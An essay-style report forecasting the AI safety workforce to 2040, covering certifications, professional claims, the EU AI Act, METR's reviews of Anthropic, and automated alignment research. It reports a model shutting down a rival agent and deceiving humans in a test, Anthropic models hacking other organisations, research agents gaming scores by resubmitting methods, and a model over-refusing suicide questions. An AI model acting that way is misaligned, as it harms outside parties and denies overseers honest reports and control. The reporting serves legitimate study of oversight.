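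In the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, an executive at the IT company HCLTech says the IAPP's certificate helps applicants stand out. The IAPP sells the certificate and co-wrote the report. Only 13 percent of the survey's respondents listed a lack of professional training or certification among their organisation's problems with AI governance, while 49 percent listed a poor understanding of the technology.

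Computer security and audit bodies also offer AI credentials. ISACA has credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and plans a governance certificate for early 2027 (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). Its AI security credential requires either the CISSP or ISACA's own certificate for security managers (InfosecTrain, *ISACA AAISM vs. IAPP AIGP*). A researcher who has spent five years studying deceptive AI models would first have to qualify in general computer security.

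EC-Council, which certifies "ethical hackers", added four AI certificates in February 2026. The announcement, published in The Hacker News as *EC-Council Expands AI Certification Portfolio to Strengthen U.S. AI Workforce Readiness* (2026), cites a projection that 700,000 Americans need retraining in AI and security. Like ISC2's workforce gap, that figure is weak evidence of how many people employers will pay for.

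The IAPP also wants to be the field's association. It describes itself as the largest association of "privacy, AI governance, and digital responsibility professionals", and its new directors include OpenAI's head of privacy law (IAPP, 2026). In March 2026 the title of its annual summit mentioned a subject besides privacy for the first time, according to *Global data-protection, AI pros set to converge on DC for IAPP summit* (Newman and Swift, 2026).

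An association that wants to represent a profession has to decide who belongs to it. The IAPP collected job advertisements from January to July 2026 and sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* concludes that AI governance "is not just one thing", and that the market must mature before the IAPP can match its job profiles to a European competence standard. Europe's standards bodies have published their own profiles of AI jobs. SFIA, which maintains a widely used list of general IT skills, translates those profiles into its own skills in *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles*. It argues that nobody needs to treat AI governance and assurance as an entirely new profession.

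### Is AI work becoming an occupation?

*NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis* (Nordfors, 2026) tested whether AI work in general has become a distinct occupation, using 8.2 million American résumés from August 2022 to January 2026. On this account, an occupation needs a shared vocabulary and a group of people who also resemble each other in other ways, and the vocabulary and the group must help hold each other together.

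Common words can create false patterns, so the method first removes the overlap expected by chance. Suppose 1 percent of résumés mention one software tool and 1 percent mention another. By chance, both would appear on about 1 in 10,000. If both appear on 1 in 500, people who use one tool probably tend to use the other. Nordfors estimated the chance level by shuffling each term among the résumés 200 times, then made the same kind of comparison between people. Finally, Nordfors removed the shared vocabulary and checked whether the people still formed a group.

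The method correctly identified two established occupations. For AI, it found that a professional vocabulary formed quickly in early 2024, but the people using it never became a distinct group. Any resemblance among them came from general terms that signal an interest in AI, not from the names of specialist tools. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing careers. Job advertisements fit this conclusion, since 51 percent of those asking for AI skills are now outside IT. However, LinkedIn ranked "AI engineer" as the fastest-growing job title of 2025, so this could change.

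The study is useful evidence about AI governance in ordinary organisations, where privacy and IT staff have mostly taken on the work as an extra duty. It can't show whether AI safety researchers form an occupation. The United States has about 170 million workers. If 1,000 of them were AI safety researchers, a representative sample of 8.2 million résumés would include about 50, or roughly one a month. The study's sample may include fewer, because its résumés came from people using online résumé-building tools.

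Nordfors also asks whether an official "AI engineer" category might help the people become a group. This is in slight tension with the theory that an occupation needs no classification system or credentialing body. But if such labels do help, the IAPP's certificate could create some of the common identity that the IAPP claims to recognise.

### Five claims to the work

Machine learning researchers say that dangerous behaviour develops in training, so only people who can experiment on a model can find and correct it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives a good example, a controlled test that a compliance lawyer would have struggled to design. Several AI agents competed in one workspace, and Anthropic's model Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*.

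The usual reply is that technical skill does not qualify researchers to decide what a result means for everyone else. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) criticises a paper by Anthropic researchers which found that models' errors become more scattered as tasks get harder. The paper predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Kinne accepts the measurements but objects that they depend on test questions with known answers, while questions in a working hospital or bank rarely have them. Reviewers at machine learning conferences check the mathematics and are poorly placed to notice that the prediction extends the results to such workplaces. Kinne's objection to this one conclusion is fair, but it does not show that people in another occupation would have done better.

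Anthropic partly agrees. In November 2026 it recommended that measurement specialists and subject experts design safety tests together, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not direct a person in crisis to the help they needed.

Security staff base their claim to AI safety work on the threat of attack. Once an AI system can read a company's email and run commands, an outsider can try to hijack it, and security teams already work to prevent such attacks. But many AI failures involve no attacker. A team trained to protect networks has no particular reason to notice if a hospital's triage system underrates the symptoms of older women.

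Privacy and compliance lawyers already do much of the work. In the IAPP's survey, half of AI governance professionals worked in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams, and 59 percent of privacy departments had taken on AI duties. These lawyers often add questions about AI to a privacy form. Their critics say a form records only what somebody has already tested. In the same survey, 49 percent complained of poor technical understanding, which suggests that many organisations test too little.

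Auditors say they know how to check a client's claims while staying independent of the client. ICAEW, the English chartered accountants' institute, welcomed the British government's plans for AI assurance (outside checks on AI systems) because the plans' emphasis on independence, competence and ethics matched its own code. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed standards that took decades to write, and nobody has comparable standards for what makes an AI model safe enough.

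Engineers from older safety fields object that others working on AI safety are starting from scratch. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) presents the view from system safety, a discipline that has dealt with software in dangerous machinery for decades. System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the operators, managers and laws around the software, so a reliable model can still be part of an unsafe system. At Three Mile Island, for example, a valve indicator light misled the operators even though it worked as designed.

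AI researchers have paid some attention to system safety. The *International AI Safety Report*, by 96 experts, to which Dobbe was responding, recommends the approach at the start of its section on reducing risks but leaves it out of the summary. A harder problem is that system safety engineers begin by listing the hazards of a particular use, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. Dobbe accepts this and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. A company already selling such a model could act on that conclusion only by building something else, so the engineers' claim is strongest for systems with a specific job, such as scoring loans.

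No occupation has full control of AI safety work so far. Researchers do most of it inside the companies that build models, and lawyers and IT staff do most of it elsewhere. This is close to what Abbott calls a division of labour.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a lot of safety work but no post equivalent to the data protection officer under the GDPR. An organisation that must have a data protection officer has to give the regulator the officer's contact details and let the officer report to top management. It may not dismiss the officer for doing the job.

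| Who has the duty | What the AI Act requires | Named safety post |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a high-risk system | Manage risks, test, keep records, allow for human oversight | None |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, keep logs | None |
| Developer of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, protect it from theft | None |

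The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, such as hiring, credit scoring or medical triage. A bank that buys a system to score loan applications has a deployer's duties, but it takes on the developer's heavier ones if it puts its own name on the system or changes it substantially. Either way, it can assign oversight to a loan officer with the necessary training and authority. The Act could therefore add many hours of safety work in banks and hospitals without adding many people. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, due in August 2026, by up to 16 months, which gave employers a reason to postpone hiring for them.

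The rules for general-purpose models have more force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, test the models itself and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, so it has good reason to employ people who can answer the Commission's questions.

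No jurisdiction appears to require companies to appoint an AI safety officer. American federal agencies have had to appoint chief AI officers since 2024, but those officials must promote the use of AI as well as manage its risks. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what an app's users see, require providers to have specialist staff in proportion to the size of the service, but don't set a number. A California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 agreed to assign responsibility for severe risks and to give the people responsible enough resources.

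### Developers or deployers?

Some people in AI safety think most safety staff should work at the few companies building the most advanced models. Researchers there can examine a model's internal workings and earlier versions, and they have the computing power to experiment on it. Fixing a fault before release also fixes it for every customer, so a thousand banks don't each have to find it themselves.

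Others want safety staff in every organisation that uses AI. A developer cannot know which records a hospital will connect to a model, or whether an agent at an insurance company needs permission to change customers' files. Practice in older industries supports this view. Airlines have directors of safety even though Boeing and Airbus employ safety engineers, and in 2011 American bank regulators told banks to check the financial models they used, including those they had bought. The shift has already begun in AI. In the IAPP's survey, 30 percent of the organisations that did not yet use AI were working on its governance. Companies at that stage often have a written policy but no dedicated staff.

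The comparison with airlines has a weakness. Regulators certify an aircraft before an airline receives it, and the airline can inspect the engines, but a hospital can't inspect a model for signs that it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

The disagreement depends mainly on which harm people expect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use in their own work. A bank or hospital could not prevent such an agent from escaping its developer's control before release, but a hospital's staff are the most likely to notice if a triage system sends the wrong patients home. It would therefore be sensible to have safety specialists both at AI developers and at the organisations that use their systems, though a specialist in model behaviour would not necessarily be good at hospital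 safety.

A job at an AI developer gives safety staff access to the model but not necessarily authority over it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers the same week. Robinson argues that the problem lies in the companies' culture, at a deeper level than specific rules or new laws.

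### Who checks the developers?

Outside reviewers are meant to make up for this lack of authority. Anthropic has used METR as a reviewer since the company's first trial report on the risk that its own models might act against it. In that report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with reviews by its own staff and by METR.

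Later reviews were more critical. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which drew on non-public material, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. Anthropic was expected to revise its report, and in May METR (2026) published the original review with an updated one and an account of the differences.

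In August Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed that judgement in October. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, sums up the review as questioning the methods but agreeing that the risk was low. METR thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than someone reading only that version would have supposed.

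In September 2026 Anthropic chose METR to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. METR could publish its criticisms, but it could not order Anthropic to change anything, whereas Hartford's inspectors could refuse to insure a boiler and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a partisan outlet, objected that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

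Personal ties do not prove bias, and METR has twice found Anthropic's reports inadequate. But such ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. When a survey asked 17 prominent AI safety experts about the field's mistakes, one of their main complaints was that the field was too insular, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Financial auditors also have personal ties to the companies they might audit, and deal with the problem through rules on which clients they may accept.

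Britain is trying to create a profession of AI auditors. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, considers three ways to guarantee the quality of outside checks. The government chose to start with the people who carry out these checks. It decided against certifying audit firms for now because the market was "too nascent" for general requirements, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains.

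In June 2026 the British government launched a consortium under BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. BCS says the consortium will also work out what information auditors should see and whether they need certificates or a register. The government values the British market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could reach £18.8 billion by 2035. That would require growth of about 30 percent a year, and the government assumes that barriers to using AI will come down.

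Better-trained auditors will not help much if developers can refuse them access, and the consortium cannot force companies to grant it. The companies that auditors would check also have a say in the rules, because the trade association techUK leads the consortium's industry advisory group (techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, 2026). The EU's code of practice goes a little further, since its signatories agreed to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, with some exceptions. California requires developers to disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but does not require them to involve outsiders.

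Compulsory audits would also need many more auditors. METR, which has about 35 staff, published its review of parts of Anthropic's February report about three months after the report came out, and its review of parts of the August report after about two months. By comparison, Google DeepMind released four models within seven weeks that autumn.

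## What do comparable fields predict about AI safety staffing?

In November 2023 Sean McGregor forecast that by 2040 AI safety would be "a profession with millions of people dedicated to advancing the cause". McGregor is a machine learning safety researcher who launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Sean McGregor*. He also called it "likely to be the last new profession", presumably because AI would do any new kind of work after that. Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, published his forecast with more than 150 other answers to a question about life in 2040.

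McGregor offered only a comparison with environmental damage such as the Cuyahoga River fires, without a calculation. Avoiding the worst of that damage took new technology, institutions and conventions. McGregor expects AI to need the same, and thinks AI safety is far harder than environmental sustainability. But the difficulty of a problem does not determine how many people employers will pay to work on it. A forecaster can estimate staffing better by extending the field's past growth, borrowing a staffing ratio from another field, or working out how many jobs a law would create.

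### Extending past growth

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) provides the trend. McAleese counted 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, later corrected to 604, and fitted a growth rate of 21 percent a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would give

620 × 1.21^15 ≈ 10,800

or about 11,000 technical staff in 2040. If the 489 non-technical staff grow at the same rate, the total is about 19,000.

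The next table starts from the same 1,109 people and applies growth rates from older safety workforces.

| Growth per year | Where it comes from | AI safety specialists in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% | Computer security, 2004–24 | 3,200 |
| 17% | Health Physics Society, first decade | 11,700 |
| 21% | Technical AI safety, 2010–25 | 19,000 |
| 32% | Facebook's safety and security staff, 2016–21 | 71,000 |
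| 57% | No precedent | 1 million |

McGregor's "millions" means at least two million people, which would take growth of 65 percent a year. Facebook grew at half that rate for only five years.

The forecast depends as much on the choice of curve as on the growth rate. For non-technical staff, McAleese found that a straight line fitted the data well, but also described growth as about 30 percent a year. The non-technical field will have about 1,000 people in 2040 if the straight line continues, or 25,000 if growth compounds at 30 percent a year.

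Even if AI safety grows by 21 percent a year, it might shrink relative to work on making AI more capable. One reader of McAleese's analysis suggested that the number of researchers doing that work is growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. At 35 percent, the number of them per technical safety researcher would be five times as high in 2040 as in 2025.

A larger starting number makes McGregor's forecast easier to reach. In SAN's *AI safety and the potential apocalypse*, an interviewee, Kasewa, puts the community of people "thinking about AI safety" in the low tens of thousands. Starting from 20,000, growth of 30 percent a year would reach a million. But presumably many of those people are not paid for it and so are not part of a workforce.

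### Borrowing a ratio

McAleese's trend leaves out the banks, hospitals and other organisations that use AI. A ratio can cover them:

AI safety staff = employees at organisations that use AI × AI safety staff per 1,000 employees ÷ 1,000

Suppose that organisations using AI employ 1 billion people worldwide in 2040. This is only a round number, and halving it would halve every result below.

| AI safety staff per 1,000 employees | Basis for the ratio | Result |
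|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Assumption: one person at a bank with 10,000 staff | 100,000 |
| 1 | US workplace safety specialists and technicians, 2024 | 1 million |
| 5 | Computer security survey, 2011 | 5 million |

The middle ratio comes from the United States, which has 163,700 workplace safety jobs and about 170 million workers. For McGregor's forecast to hold, employers would have to hire AI safety staff at about twice that rate, which is not absurd. However, ratios in young fields are unreliable, as the conflicting surveys of computer security showed.

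### Counting the posts a law would create

About 500,000 organisations had registered a data protection officer under European Union law by 2019. If the EU required the same organisations to appoint an AI safety officer, it would create about 500,000 posts.

The 500,000 posts would create far fewer jobs if organisations shared officers, as they do for data protection in France, where there are about 2.9 organisations to each officer. At that ratio, 172,000 people would fill the posts. If employers again hired only a tenth of them from outside, that would be about 17,000 people.

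The result depends heavily on how many organisations the law covers. If other large economies copied the European law and 2 million organisations had to comply, 690,000 people would hold the posts. If the duty applied only to the companies that build the most capable models, and there were 20 of them, the law would create 20 posts. Nobody can narrow this range much before seeing a draft. The privacy association had the final text of the law when it made its forecast for data protection officers, and the forecast was still badly wrong.

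### Why the estimates disagree

The three methods count different people. McAleese's trend covers full-time specialists, mostly at organisations devoted to AI safety. The ratio covers anyone an ordinary employer might assign to the work, and the mandate covers anyone who holds a post, even if it takes an hour a week.

Converting the results to full-time equivalents brings them closer together. So far, most employers have given AI governance to existing staff as an extra duty. Suppose this continues, with each legally required post taking a tenth of a working week and each person in the ratio estimate spending the same share on AI safety.

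| Estimate for 2040 | People | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Trend at 21 percent | 19,000 | 19,000 |
| European mandate | 172,000 | 50,000 |
| Ratio of 1 per 1,000 | 1 million | 100,000 |

The largest headcount is more than 50 times the smallest, but the largest amount of work is only about five times the smallest. This smaller gap depends on the assumption that the million people each spend a tenth of their week on AI safety. If they worked on it full time, as American workplace safety specialists do in their field, the amounts of work would differ as much as the headcounts.

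All three estimates could also be right. In 2040 there could be 19,000 specialists and a million bank, hospital and government employees with some responsibility for AI. Workplace safety in Germany already follows this pattern. But McGregor predicted a profession, which would not include a loan officer who spends a few hours a week checking an AI system. Millions of people are much more likely to have some responsibility for AI as part of another job than to make a profession of it.

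### Which older field is the best guide?

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster learns from. McAleese finds it hard to choose one for AI safety because the possible cases vary so much. The Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone.

McAleese prefers to compare AI safety with recent research projects that have a specific technical goal. The Human Genome Project had about 3,000 researchers, the ITER fusion experiment has about 5,000 staff, and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took roughly 2,000 researchers and 3,000 people in manufacturing and logistics. These figures are rough because they came from ChatGPT with web search. McAleese concludes that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem.

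The size of the genome project shows how many people it took to read the genome once, whereas somebody has to inspect boilers every year. Research projects are a reasonable guide to AI safety staffing only if researchers can find a solution that works everywhere with little upkeep. McAleese's examples are also mostly successes, and a list of failed projects might include many of the same size. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many, which is a good reason to hire more people but doesn't show that anyone will.

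Another reader compared the number of people working on AI safety with the number working on climate change, to show how tiny the field is. McGregor also compares AI safety with environmental work. Pollution, like AI, comes from a huge number of organisations and mostly harms outsiders, so laws had to create much of the demand for specialists. But a third reader objected that official "green jobs" are not research jobs. The official American count of green jobs for 2011 was about 70 times the narrowest count of specialists. If AI safety had 2 million workers by an equally generous definition, the same ratio would imply only about 29,000 specialists, which is not far from the trend estimate.

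Computer security is a closer match for organisations that use AI. It deals with software, almost every large organisation needs it, and many of its workers have other duties. It grew to more than 5 million people within about 35 years. The main difference is who suffers when protection fails. A bank has good reason to pay for protection against hackers and against AI systems that approve bad loans, because both can lose it money, but it has less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers. Computer security is therefore a poor guide to how many people will work on the most severe risks, unless the law makes companies pay for harm to others.

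Nuclear safety looks like a better comparison for those risks, since a few companies run very dangerous technology under a regulator that can shut them down. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those on domestic safety rules are fairly optimistic. Their recommendations include an outside body with a clear power to audit developers, and a requirement that developers show risks stay below a set limit.

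Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is harder to detect than uranium, and that private companies lead its development. Experts also disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz replies that an analogy can help even when two technologies differ, because it can supply useful concepts, show which policies failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. This is a sensible defence of using the analogy in policy debates, but none of those uses produces a headcount. Copying a staffing ratio requires the two fields to be similar, so the critics' objections apply in full.

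Nuclear history offers another reason not to calculate staff numbers from the size of the danger. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that the international rules on nuclear technology were the ones states would accept, which were not always the most foolproof. The number of inspectors also depends on what states will accept.

The choice of reference class should therefore depend on the employer. For developers, nuclear plants and research projects suggest thousands of specialists, perhaps tens of thousands. If 20 companies each had 200 safety staff, about as many as Olson counted at OpenAI, they would employ 4,000 in total. For organisations that use AI, computer security and data protection suggest hundreds of thousands of people or more, most of them part-time. All these fields have survived, so estimates based on them leave out the possibility that AI safety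 will disappear as a field, as Year 2000 work did.

### When AI does the research

These comparisons all assume that people do the safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI could do some of it instead. They chose ten known faults of language models, such as deceiving users, flattering them, or obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, carrying out each one in about half an hour on one chip, and sharing the results.

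The agents tried to raise this score on several tests at once:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

For example, a model that answered honestly in 60 percent of tests before retraining and 90 percent afterwards would have closed 75 percent of the gap to 100 percent. Chen and colleagues combined the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

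The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic.

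An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working 6.4 hours each would cost about $130, not counting the chips, and one researcher working eight hours would cost $1,200.

The contest was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result also looks better than it is because it was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. But in another of their experiments, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which suggests that people may not be needed at every stage.

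A second experiment more closely resembled the work of an AI company. Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The retrained model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

All of this worked because tests for the faults already existed. The agents could not have searched for a fix to a danger that nobody had thought to measure. They also needed supervision, since a monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating consisted of resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

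### Judging the results

Deciding which research is worth doing is harder to automate. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to compare research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had a clear and confident preference. An estimated 77 percent of other researchers' choices matched those preferences. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent of them, and most models did little better than chance.

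With so few pairs, even 60 percent is weak evidence of skill, because it means about 55 correct answers when guessing would give 46 on average. The human standard is also limited, since researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and noted that the models had also used very little reasoning, so both might improve with more time.

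Bad judgement matters more when AI produces a lot of research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to mislead them. Training rewards AI for work that human reviewers approve, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

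Separate studies may also share a mistake. If three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. That rises to one time in ten if a single shared flaw causes every miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect more shared flaws when copies of the same AI model do all the research.

Similar problems may arise in older safety fields. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models what happens when AI drafts a list of hazards for, say, a care robot and an engineer then reviews it. The engineer spends most of the time checking the draft, thinks mainly of similar hazards, and doubts any finding that the AI did not make. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review. The share of hazards found is

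AI's share + (1 − AI's share) × engineer's usual share × what remains of the engineer's ability

In Siddique's example, the AI finds 65 percent of hazards and an engineer working alone finds 85 percent. An engineer who reviews the AI's draft in a hurry keeps only about 10 percent of their ability to find anything new, so together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.10, or 68 percent. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, they find 90 percent.

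Siddique chose these numbers for illustration and did not measure them. The conclusion also depends on how good the AI is. Siddique writes that drafting with AI first does no harm once the AI finds 74 percent of hazards, but the formula gives a threshold of about 84 percent. Future models may well exceed that threshold. Siddique also cites a field experiment with 758 consultants that lends some support to the general concern. In it, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

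### Fewer people or more?

One view is that automation will shrink the AI safety workforce. If agents can do a researcher's work for a tenth of the price, employers will hire fewer researchers. TikTok has already replaced many of its moderators with automation. *Can we safely automate alignment research* predicts that automated researchers will do a huge amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to check AI. If that work succeeds, checking AI will also require fewer people.

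The opposite view is that automating research will create more work for people. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more promising research directions than researchers to pursue them. Agents could pursue many more of these directions, but people would have to choose among them and judge the results. Chen and colleagues' agents wrote up 1,601 methods, and one person spending an hour on each would need most of a working year to read them all.

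The disagreement is partly about quantities:

people needed = amount of safety work × share that people must do ÷ work per person

Suppose AI takes over 90 percent of the work. If the total amount of work grows fivefold, the field will need half as many people as before. If it grows twentyfold, the field will need twice as many. Nobody knows how much the work will grow, but the amount of AI research and the number of AI systems in use are both rising quickly, so a large increase is plausible.

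However, a need for checking does not guarantee that anyone will be hired to do it. Chen and colleagues had an AI monitor approve each method's code before it ran, and no law required them to read the code for all 1,601 methods themselves. A company racing its competitors may also rely on an AI monitor when it works with more dangerous models. Bowkis and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that more reviewers would help, since some mistakes will fool all of them. Automation is therefore more likely to increase the number of human checkers where a regulator, insurer or customer insists on them. Elsewhere it will probably reduce the number of people per project, as it has in content moderation.

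### Little time to form a profession

AI may also change too fast for a profession to form around it. The boiler code appeared almost fifty years after Hartford hired its first inspectors, and health physicists worked for 18 years before their first certification examination. The rules and examinations stayed useful because boilers and radiation changed slowly.

The UK's AI Security Institute recently spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Its fastest run cost about $50. Britain's cyber security agency then advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Professional exams would be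 hard to write for a field in which correct answers may become wrong within a year.

The pace could increase further. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement. If AI soon does most AI research, the number of human safety staff may matter for only a few years.

A forecast for 2040 could miss an earlier peak in staffing. Suppose the field grows by 40 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, then shrinks by 10 percent a year as AI takes over the work. It would have about 6,000 people in 2030 and 2,100 in 2040. A university that planned its courses around the 2040 figure would train too few people for 2030 and finish training many of them too late.

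Fast progress could still leave a large workforce, because hospitals and governments usually adopt new technology more slowly than laboratories develop it, and their legal duties can outlast the reason for them. The broad count of safety staff could keep growing for years after AI has taken over most research.

### What would change the estimates

A serious accident would mainly change the growth rate. If one raised growth in the number of specialists to 40 percent a year for five years before it returned to 21 percent, the estimate for 2040 would double from 19,000 to about 40,000. Much of the hiring might come later than that, as it did at nuclear plants after Three Mile Island. A government might also respond by stopping development of the most advanced models, which would leave developers with fewer new models to test.

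An insurer's requirement would change the ratio. Suppose insurers would cover a million organisations only if an inspector spent two days a year checking each one's AI systems. An inspector who made visits on 200 days a year could check 100 organisations, so insurers would need 10,000 inspectors. The organisations would probably assign their own staff to prepare for the visits, who could easily outnumber the inspectors. Some works in Hatz's review draw on nuclear liability law, which makes operators responsible for accidents and often requires them to hold insurance. Similar rules for AI would give insurers a reason to inspect developers too.

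The effect of a staffing mandate would depend on details such as whether organisations could share a consultant. If the hypothetical European law let one consultant serve ten organisations, 50,000 people could fill its 500,000 posts. If it required a full-time officer at each organisation, it would need 500,000 people and ten times as many hours as in the earlier estimate.
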